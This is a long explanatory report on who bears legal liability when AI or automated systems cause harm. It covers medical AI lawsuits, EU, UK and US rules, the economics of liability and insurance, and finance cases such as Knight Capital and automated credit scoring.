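If the AI missed the bleed, the patient may sue its developer for making a defective product. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If it does, Selbst explains, the patient can allege three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, as when a soda bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every copy has it. The third kind is a failure to warn, for example about a type of bleed the software often misses.

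A missed bleed will usually lead to an argument about design. Some courts ask what safety consumers expect. Others weigh risks against benefits and ask whether the developer failed to use a reasonable alternative design that would have made the product reasonably safe. Suppose the software raises an alert when it puts the chance of a bleed above 20%, and it put the patient's at 15%, so it raised no alert. His expert says that the developer should have set the threshold at 10%. For every 10,000 scans, that would catch five more bleeds but also raise 300 more false alarms, and radiologists who see too many false alarms may start to ignore them. The patient can therefore lose even though a 10% threshold would have caught his bleed.

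He might also sue the developer for negligence, for example because it did not test the software properly. He would need internal company documents and an expert who can interpret them. Whichever claim he chooses, the developer will point out that a radiologist read the scan after its software did and made the final decision. Its contract with the hospital probably supports this, because licences for medical software typically leave clinical decisions to the customer. Mello advised hospitals to bargain over such terms and make developers bear a fair share of the liability. She thought hospitals were in a strong position in 2024, when many vendors were eager to sell.

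### The heart screening case in Alabama

The Supreme Court of Alabama ruled on a licence of this kind in May 2023, in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, published by Justia. In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, went to a clinic that offered up to 31 tests under a licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff measured his heart by ultrasound and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software classed them as normal. A nurse practitioner went through the report with him in September and, according to his mother, gave him a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of a heart condition he had been born with.

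HeartWise and the clinic had each done part of the work. One of the clinic's doctors testified that, as far as he knew, the clinic had sent HeartWise only the measurements and not the ultrasound images of Sampson's heart, and that nobody had interpreted the images before Sampson died.

Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. HeartWise compared its program to an X-ray, a tool whose results a doctor has to interpret. Its licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care".

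The court rejected the widow's negligence claim against HeartWise. It read the licence as making the company responsible for entering the measurements correctly and for the accuracy of the rules in its software. She had instead accused the company of misreading the tests and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, but reading the tests and making referrals were the doctors' responsibilities. Her own cardiologist blamed the clinic for using the program on a man of 29 when HeartWise had built it for people in their fifties. On appeal the widow suggested that HeartWise had designed its tests badly, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts had not testified to it.

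The licence helped HeartWise but did not make it immune. A patient who alleged that the software's rules were wrong, and had an expert to prove it, might succeed where the plaintiff failed. HeartWise also still faced a fraud claim over its advertising. Its brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but in court the company said its program screened patients and did not diagnose them. The judges let this claim continue because a jury could find that HeartWise's website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic.

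They also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, who had never asked the lower court to dismiss them. The ruling decided only which claims could proceed, not who had to pay. HeartWise's software applied screening rules from a university heart centre, so the case is only a rough guide to how courts will treat AI that learns from data. But a developer of X-ray software could make the same argument about who interprets the result.

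### The European Union's new rules

European law will soon make it easier to sue developers. The European Union's Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including stand-alone programs, software used as an online service, and AI systems, as Pliauskaite explains in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive will not help a patient whose hospital used software already on sale by then.

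Chambers' *Defective by design* notes that injured people have found it hard to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, because manufacturers know far more about their products. Under the directive, a patient who presents enough facts to make his claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results.

The court must presume that the software is defective if the developer refuses, if the software breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that the software was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused his injury. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions. These rules could help patients most with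 the opaque models that Mello thought they would struggle to sue over.

The directive also limits the defence that a professional made the final decision. A developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm. If defective software and a careless radiologist together caused the brain damage, the patient can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from the radiologist or the hospital under national law. But the patient must first prove the defect, and the developer can argue that people are entitled to expect less of a tool that a specialist is supposed to check than of one that works alone.

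The directive does not change the law of negligence, which still governs most claims against radiologists and hospitals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive with common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* explains, but it has since withdrawn the proposal. The withdrawal may have made little difference to patients in cases like the stroke example, because the drafters assumed that a claim against a clinician who acted on an AI's advice was no harder than any other negligence claim. Berz disagrees, because a clinician may be unable to understand or question the advice.

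### The British statement and the Californian statute

The United Kingdom has no law specifically on liability for AI. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a statement on how the existing law of England and Wales applies to harm caused by AI, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce is a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge and supported by the Ministry of Justice. It concluded that the law of contract, negligence and product liability can deal with most disputes about AI. The statement does not bind judges, but lawyers expect it to influence them.

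Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce expects professionals to face claims, and possibly liability, both for using AI carelessly and for not using it when a competent colleague would have. A radiologist at a hospital without bleed-detection software could therefore face criticism once most hospitals have it.

A developer's liability depends heavily on how far the AI acts alone. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. The taskforce added that liability also depends on how closely people supervised the AI or should have supervised it. If a hospital let the software clear CT scans without a radiologist, the stroke patient would have a better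 claim against the hospital and the developer than if a radiologist had signed the report. The problem that Selbst describes could still arise under the exception for unforeseeable acts.

The taskforce also thinks a court could reduce the damages of a claimant who ignored an AI's instructions or failed to step in when errors appeared. This could affect a business that uses AI and loses money, but it should not affect the stroke patient, who never used the software and couldn't have corrected it.

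In the final version of its statement, the taskforce said more about two doctrines that could help hospital patients, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An organisation cannot escape a non-delegable duty by giving the work to somebody else. If a hospital owes such a duty, it may have to answer for scans it sends to an outside firm. The doctrine of material contribution can help a patient whose injury has several inseparable causes, such as a bleed that was already growing and a drug that made it worse. In some cases the patient can succeed by proving that the negligence contributed significantly to the injury, even if he can't prove he would otherwise have escaped it.

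California has passed a narrower law, Assembly Bill 316, which has been in force since January 2026. When an AI has allegedly caused harm, anyone who developed, modified or used it may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame somebody else. The law therefore matters most where an AI acted without a reviewer. In the case of the missed bleed, the developer would not need to say that its software acted alone, because it could say that the radiologist made the decision.

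## Whether liability makes the use of AI safer

California's law stops a company from blaming its AI, but the company can still blame the radiologist. Which of them has to pay matters to the injured patient, who needs the money, and to later patients, because a party that expects to pay for an error has a reason to prevent it. Economists therefore judge a liability rule largely by what it leads people to do before anyone is hurt.

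### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Suppose the errors of some X-ray software cause $10 million of harm a year across the hospitals that use it. The developer can halve the harm by spending $1 million on better testing and a more cautious setting. Clinicians can cut whatever harm remains by 30% by spending $2 million worth of time on more careful checks.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
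|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Clinicians only | $2m | $7m | $9m |
| Developer only | $1m | $5m | $6m |
| Both | $3m | $3.5m | $6.5m |

The developer is the least-cost avoider, since it can prevent $5 million of harm by spending $1 million. Once it has done so, the clinicians' checks cost $2 million and prevent only another $1.5 million of harm, so the total cost of precautions and harm is lowest when the developer acts alone. However, patients suffer least when both act. If the true value of the injuries is more than a third higher than these figures, the clinicians' checks are also worth their cost.

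If the law makes only the clinicians pay for the harm, they will spend $2 million to avoid $3 million of it. The developer will do nothing, because it would spend $1 million and save nothing. The total is $9 million. If the law makes only the developer pay, the total is $6 million. Patients could receive full compensation under either rule, but making only the clinicians pay costs $3 million more a year.

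The safeguard would be worth buying even if the developer paid for only 30% of the harm, because it would save the developer at least $1.05 million whatever the clinicians did.

Liability is harder to share well when both sides should take care. Suppose the clinicians' checks cost $1 million instead of $2 million. The total cost is now lowest, at $5.5 million, when both sides act. But if courts split every claim equally, the clinicians will skip the checks, because checks that prevent $1.5 million of harm save them only $750,000. Negligence law can avoid this problem by making a clinician who skips a reasonable check pay for the harm it would have prevented, while one who makes the check pays nothing. If the developer pays for the remaining harm, it still has a reason to improve the software. This works only if courts can tell what a reasonable check is, and they have had little practice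 with AI.

### Why contracts often leave a bad rule in place

If only the clinicians are liable, they could in theory pay the developer to make its software safer. The safeguard would cut their annual losses from $9 million to $5 million, so any price between $1 million and $4 million would benefit both sides. The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain freely and easily will reach such a deal whichever of them is legally liable.

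One obstacle is the number of buyers. If 100 hospitals use the software, the safeguard is worth an average of $40,000 to each, and at least 25 would have to pay for it together. A hospital that contributed nothing would get the same improved software.

Buyers also can't easily see whether a developer has tested its product well. A developer could show its confidence by promising a large payment if the product fails, since a careless competitor could not afford to make the same promise. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, builds a mathematical model of such promises in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. He calibrated the model from legal sources instead of estimating it from market data. He applies it to firms that promise that a competent person oversees their AI. A customer can see that the firm has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would catch an error.

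In Bauer's model, the promised payment has to be large enough to compensate the customer, but no more than the firm can afford or a court will enforce. If a customer can prove only half of the failures that harm it, the firm has to promise twice the loss for each proven failure. American courts generally won't enforce an agreed payment far above the loss. English courts may, if the payment protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as such an interest.

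Contracts can also cancel the effect of a good liability rule. If the law made the developer liable but the hospital had promised to reimburse it, the developer would again gain nothing from the safeguard. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided", because responsibility often belongs with the developer, the vendor or whoever bought or installed the technology.

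Mello thought in 2024 that hospitals were in a strong position to refuse bad terms. The law professor Frank Pasquale is less hopeful in Brookings' *When medical robots fail*. He argues that weak competition law and strict intellectual property rules have let a few firms dominate the AI and robotics industry, so surgeons sued over a faulty product can't count on the manufacturer to improve it when they complain. They could both be right, because a hospital can bargain harder over chest X-ray software that has several rivals than over a surgical robot that has none.

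### Where the threat of paying fails

Liability does little to deter companies that have too few assets to pay for the harm they could cause. Suppose the $10 million of expected harm comes from a 10% chance each year of a fault that does $100 million of damage, and the safeguard halves that chance. A start-up with $2 million of assets can lose only $2 million, so the safeguard reduces its expected loss by only $100,000 a year. Spending $1 million on the safeguard would make financial sense only if the company had more than $20 million to lose. If the fault occurred, the start-up's patients would also recover at most 2% of their losses.

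Other harms never lead to a claim. If the developer pays for only one harm in ten, the safeguard saves it $500,000 and again isn't worth buying. AI can make such harms hard to notice. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts worry software used to sort patients by urgency could misjudge a case without the attending doctor knowing. The AMA says AI could make a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A patient who waited too long because of such an error might never learn of it.

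Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, a contributor's proposal from January 2026, calls for time-stamped logs of the model's version, output and stated confidence. With these logs, a patient's lawyer could trace more errors to their source, which would increase the pressure on developers even if the law stayed the same.

The threat of a lawsuit also can't correct a mistake that people don't know they are making. In an experiment that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. These clinicians presumably thought they were using their own judgement.

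Where liability does change behaviour, it may encourage the wrong kind of caution, such as ordering needless CT scans or agreeing with the AI for legal protection. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from a malpractice-insurance viewpoint, says that insurers expect notes explaining why a doctor agreed or disagreed with the software. But its checklist for daily practice includes detailed notes only for cases where the doctor disagrees. If disagreeing takes more writing than agreeing, a busy doctor has another reason to agree.

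Liability can keep a beneficial tool off the market. Suppose software prevents 100 strokes a year and causes ten serious bleeds. Its maker may have to pay for the bleeds, but nobody pays it for each stroke it prevents. If the claims exceed what hospitals will pay for the software, the maker will withdraw it, and 90 more patients a year will come to harm.

Vague law may deter companies more than strict law, because a company can include a known cost in its price but may stay out of a market where it can't estimate the cost. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a 2025 World Health Organization survey in Europe found that legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to AI adoption. Fewer than one country in ten had standards for who is liable when an AI makes an error.

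### What malpractice law has done to medical care

The best available evidence comes from ordinary malpractice, and it gives little support to the idea that lawsuits make doctors safer. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), a review in JAMA by Mello and three colleagues, examined 37 studies. Of the 20 that compared the risk of being sued with death rates outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found that greater liability reduced them.

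Active-duty members of the American military cannot sue over care in military hospitals, but their families can. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) and found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This implies that doctors respond to liability partly by ordering care that does little good. Military doctors still answer to their superiors, so the study doesn't show what would happen if nobody held doctors to account.

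Liability may do little to make doctors' use of AI safer, because individual doctors rarely face a claim. Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year* reports an AMA survey in which 1.8% of physicians said in 2024 that they had been sued in the past year, down from 2.3% in 2016. The risk over a career is much greater, and 53.1% of general surgeons had been sued at least once. But an insurer usually pays, and a doctor's premium depends on much besides her own care, including state law. In 2025, 39.9% of the premiums in a separate AMA survey rose, although the share of doctors facing lawsuits had not. In California, premiums rose by an average of 11.6% between 2022 and 2023, when the state raised its limit on damages for losses such as pain and suffering.

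Anaesthesia is the usual counterexample. David Hyman and Charles Silver discussed it in a 2005 article, *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* American anaesthetists faced high malpractice premiums in the 1980s, and their professional society responded by studying old claims to find out what had gone wrong. The profession adopted standards for monitoring patients' breathing and oxygen, and anaesthesia became much safer. Monitoring equipment was also improving at the time, so liability can't explain all of the gain in safety.

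The anaesthetists' success depended on an organisation that could study many accidents and change practice everywhere. An AI developer can similarly learn of errors from many hospitals and correct every copy of its software. Liability may therefore have more effect on developers than the weak results for individual doctors suggest, but no study has tested this yet.

### Who would pay under each proposal

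The AMA has sought to limit physicians' liability for AI since 2023, and its proposals became more detailed in autumn 2026. On 13 October it published a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical work. The framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains. This comes close to the economists' idea of the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost.

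The AMA also published a framework specifically on liability that month. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses can shift the cost of a faulty product back to a hospital that couldn't have fixed it.

In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to shield physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. Developers would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, health insurer or technology vendor that required the use of a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that resulted. The policy also seeks to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or reject its recommendation,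 according to NewsBreak.

Much of this would give the right party a reason to act. In the worked example, it would lead the developer to buy the safeguard. A hospital that makes its radiologists use a tool usually also decides how many films they must read, so it should answer for the result. But a physician might be protected whether she accepted or rejected the AI's advice, and she would then have no legal reason to work out when it was wrong. Much depends on what lawmakers mean by using a tool "as intended". If the instructions require a radiologist to read the whole film, and she misses an obvious tumour because she didn't, she should not be protected.

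Pasquale would make the liability rule depend on whether the AI assists a professional or replaces one. His example is software that handles prescriptions. If it wrongly warns a doctor that two drugs may interact, she can override it. The patient should be able to sue both her and the vendor, but should have to prove carelessness. If the software prevents her from prescribing the drugs together and the patient needed both, the vendor should pay without proof of carelessness. He thinks this would encourage companies to keep improving their products and discourage them from automating too early.

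He also wants to limit the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to patients by warning the professional who uses its product. In another of his examples, a surgical robot should sound an alarm before it cuts a tendon, but the alarm fails. He argues that the patient should be able to find out whether the vendor acted reasonably, even though a surgeon was controlling the robot.

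Pasquale's rule has a drawback when an autonomous system is safer than the people it replaces. Suppose doctors harm 200 of every 10,000 patients, 40 of them through carelessness, while software harms 50. Under negligence law, the doctors' insurers pay for 40 injuries. If the software's maker has to pay for all 50, it pays for more injuries than the insurers do, even though its system is safer. Pasquale accepts that legislatures may limit compensation to avoid discouraging innovation, but injured patients would then receive less.

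A company could also try to escape strict liability by adding a reviewer in name only. If a radiologist has 29 seconds to approve each report, the software is in practice replacing her, even if it officially only assists her. Courts would have to ask whether she could really have changed the result. Bauer describes a similar test in the European Commission's draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, a high-risk system stays high-risk when a person is added who can't in fact overturn its output.

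The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead shield AI developers from civil claims over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish technical details of their models and explain the models' known limitations. The shield would not cover recklessness or fraud. The bill went to a Senate committee and will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of the current Congress in January 2027.

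Under the RISE Act, the developer in the worked example would have no direct reason to buy the safeguard. The bill's supporters can answer that disclosure lets buyers see which product is safer and pay more for it. That might work for a large hospital that can test the software itself, but a family doctor would have to trust the technical document. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, also told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does, a trend the bill goes against.

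| Proposal | Who mainly pays | Total in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| AMA, October 2026 | Each party, for the risks it controls | $6m |
| AMA, November 2026 | The developer, or whoever requires the tool | $6m if the developer pays |
| Pasquale | The developer if AI replaces a professional; any careless party if it assists | $6m |
| RISE Act | The professional | $9m, unless disclosure leads buyers to demand the safeguard |

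These totals assume that courts would find a developer careless for not spending $1 million to prevent $5 million of harm, and that the developer can pay. If the clinicians' checks cost $1 million, the AMA's November policy could lead to a total of $6 million instead of $5.5 million, because protected clinicians would have less reason to check.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well AI performs, because it can be hard to see how the AI works and so to identify faults, according to Bettelheim. Developers are well placed to compare results across many sites, but only the hospital knows that it has replaced its scanner or halved its radiologists' reading time. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods of evaluating medical devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's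 risk. AdvaMed's argument is about regulation rather than liability, but if regulators required less monitoring, fewer faults might come to light, and injured patients would find it harder to prove a claim.

### What insurers add and what the 2026 exclusions remove

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of the start-up with $2 million of assets. If the law required it to insure against the full $100 million of damage, a fair premium, ignoring overheads, would be $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it. The start-up would save $5 million in premiums by spending $1 million on the safeguard, and its patients could collect what it owed them.

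This works only if the insurer can tell whether the start-up has the safeguard. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the policy protects the start-up from the consequences of its carelessness and gives it no reason to improve. An insurer can demand test results, audit the company's records, or refuse to cover untested uses. Bauer argues that insurance from a company that doesn't monitor its customer is no evidence of the product's quality, however large the policy.

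Good monitoring is hard when the product is new and has few past claims. An insurer also relies on claims arriving at different times. If every hospital uses the same faulty model, one error can produce claims from all of them in the same month, so the insurer needs far more money in reserve than its average losses would require. Doctronic's malpractice policy shows that some insurers will cover an autonomous system with a narrow task, but much of the market is moving away from such coverage.

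Until recently, ordinary policies often covered harm from AI because nothing in them excluded it. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes how this is changing. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for general business policies:

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
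|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Claims under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work |

Many leading insurers have filed to adopt these forms, and others have written their own. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Hamilton Select has an exclusion for professional liability policies, which cover malpractice. It applies when the insured person or business uses generative AI.

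An AI that drafts a radiology report is generative, but a program that only gives a mammogram a risk score may not be, so it could fall outside the standard exclusions and still come under Berkley's. According to National Law Review, some definitions are broad enough to include predictive text and clinical software that hospitals have used for years. A hospital could argue that such wording is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

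National Law Review gives the example of an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes. The scribe invents an important detail, the physician doesn't notice, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. If the physician read the note and missed the error, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, and her professional insurance should pay unless it has an AI exclusion. The position is less clear if the software put the invented detail straight into a prescription without anyone reading it. The hospital's general insurance may not help, because it excludes professional services.

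Insurance can give a hospital a reason to employ someone to review an AI's output, regardless of how many errors she catches. If her approval turns an uncertain claim into an ordinary malpractice claim, the hospital benefits even if she approves everything. An insurer could prevent this by asking for the reviewers' measured catch rate before setting the premium.

Under the exclusions, the hospital or developer is still liable but has to pay from its own funds. That may make a large hospital more careful, but a small clinic may be unable to pay. Firms without cover also lose an insurer that might have inspected the software. In Bauer's model, the damage can outlast the exclusions in countries with rules like England's. Without insurance, firms can't back promises to pay sums large enough to distinguish good oversight from bad, so courts see no interest that would justify making a firm pay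 more than the customer's actual loss. If enough cover is lost for long enough, courts keep that view even after insurers return.

The exclusions also complicate the AMA's plan for compulsory developer insurance. If lawmakers require cover that few insurers will sell, small developers may have to leave the market, while a large company could cover its own losses if the law allowed it. The requirement would keep out companies that couldn't compensate their victims, but it would also leave hospitals with fewer suppliers and less power to bargain over safety.

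## Finance: automated decisions with limits, refunds and a liable firm

Banks and brokers have let computers act alone for decades. A card issuer's system accepts or declines a payment in about a second, trading programs send orders faster than anyone could read them, and many lenders grant or refuse small loans without a loan officer. Errors can cost people a lot of money, so finance is a good test of Doctorow's conclusion that full automation pays only where errors do not matter.

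Most of this software follows fixed rules or fairly simple statistics. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed British financial firms in 2024, only 2% of the AI uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions. Finance is therefore better evidence of how to work without a reviewer than of how reliable modern AI is.

A defender of Doctorow can also point out that a single error in finance is usually small. A shopper whose card fails can try another, and a broker that buys 100 shares by mistake can sell them for nearly the same price. But a program can repeat a small error millions of times before anyone stops it.

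### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August it lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, brought a case against the firm and settled it with the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

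The update was for a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight ran the program on eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and it never retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

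When the market opened, the signal started Power Peg on the eighth server, and the program kept sending orders because it received no instruction to stop. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Between 8.01 and the market's opening at 9.30, its system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The screen they were watching did not display the limits, raised no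 alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

These people were humans on the loop, and they could see that something was wrong. Knight had never told them when to disconnect a faulty program from the market, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading.

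Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Some other investors traded at distorted prices, but most of the known loss fell on Knight. It therefore had about as strong a financial reason to be careful as any liability rule could give it, yet it skipped a simple second check. Ten months earlier, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It had fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

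### Limits that apply before the trade

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers send orders through their connection. Before a trade, the broker's systems must block:

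- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit;
- orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must generally run these controls itself, so a hedge fund that trades through it can't loosen its own limits. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception. A broker may hand over certain regulatory controls to a client that is itself a broker, if the client is better placed to apply them and is not trading for its own account.

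The broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 without noticing that it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

Under this rule, people set limits in advance and the computer rejects any order that would exceed them, so nobody has to approve individual orders. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. If they grew steadily, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight lost about 7% of their value, so an automatic stop at $2 million might have reduced the loss to about $140,000.

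A cap like this reduces expected harm without making errors less frequent. In a hypothetical example, a trading program has a 10% chance each year of developing a fault that loses $1 million a minute, and staff need 45 minutes to stop it. A cap would halt the program once it has lost $2 million, but would also halt it needlessly five times a year, costing $100,000 each time.

| | No cap | Cap of $2 million |
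|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault each year | 10% | 10% |
| Loss if the fault occurs | $45m | $2m |
| Expected loss from faults | $4.5m | $0.2m |
| Cost of needless halts | $0 | $0.5m |
| Total expected cost a year | $4.5m | $0.7m |

A tighter cap can leave the firm worse off. A cap of $200,000 would prevent another $180,000 a year in losses from faults, but if it caused 50 needless halts instead of five, the firm would be better off with no cap.

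Limits also do little when many firms make the same mistake together. If 100 firms may each sell up to $50 million of shares, they can sell $5 billion in one morning without any of them breaking its limit. Limits can also make a fall in prices worse. A firm that reaches its loss limit often closes its positions, and if it does so by selling, it pushes prices down further and brings the next firm closer to its own limit.

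On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that a large investor's program was selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. Automated traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's own system paused trading for five seconds. An exchange can pause trading for everyone because it handles all the orders, whereas a broker can limit only the orders that pass through it.

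The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could increase this risk. If many firms use similar models, they may take similar positions and react the same way when markets are under stress.

### When a refused borrower can't see the error

Knight knew within the hour that its program had failed, but a lender may never learn that it has refused a good borrower. Its records show which of its loans went bad, but not whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

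The lender also loses much less from a wrong refusal than from a bad loan. Suppose it earns £300 when a borrower repays and loses £5,000 when one defaults. If each of 100 applicants has a 6% chance of defaulting, the lender would expect to earn £28,200 and lose £30,000 by lending to them all, so it refuses them all, although 94 would have repaid. If its model has overestimated the risk and the true figure is 3%, the lender gives up a profit of £14,100, and 97 people who would have repaid go without a loan. It could discover the mistake by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but this would lead to some extra defaults.

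Automated lending can therefore be profitable while much of the harm from its errors falls on other people, as Doctorow feared for medicine. A refused applicant can try another lender, but this doesn't help much if both lenders buy the same score.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. When a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

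The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court rejected this argument because it would have left the applicant with no way to get an explanation from the agency, and the lender couldn't explain the score.

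The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judgment therefore makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign off on whatever decision the score implies. It leaves open how much independent judgement is enough and gives no percentage, but an officer who departs from the score in one case out of 50 probably adds too little.

The court went further in February 2025 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. An agency that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs both sides' interests. In November 2025 the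 European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under that proposal, applicants could still ask for a human to intervene.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act normally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant of a refusal. The lender must also give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. If the lender used a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it, so that the applicant can dispute mistakes.

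A lender's reasons for refusing credit are most useful to the applicant when the data are wrong. If the lender cites missed payments and she has never missed one, she can find out whether the credit agency has confused her with somebody else. The reasons are less useful when the model is wrong. A model may penalise people too heavily for having moved recently, and "short time at current address" would then accurately explain a bad decision. Somebody has to examine many decisions together to find that error.

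### Checking the model and limiting the agent

American bank supervisors have long asked banks to examine their models in this way. Their main guidance, SR 11-7, dated from 2011. In April 2026 three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts question a model's assumptions and have enough influence to get it changed. Under the guidance, banks should generally test a model before first using it, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. They should also consider their models together, because several may rely on the same data and go wrong at once.

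The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the one of the three agencies that supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies said they would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

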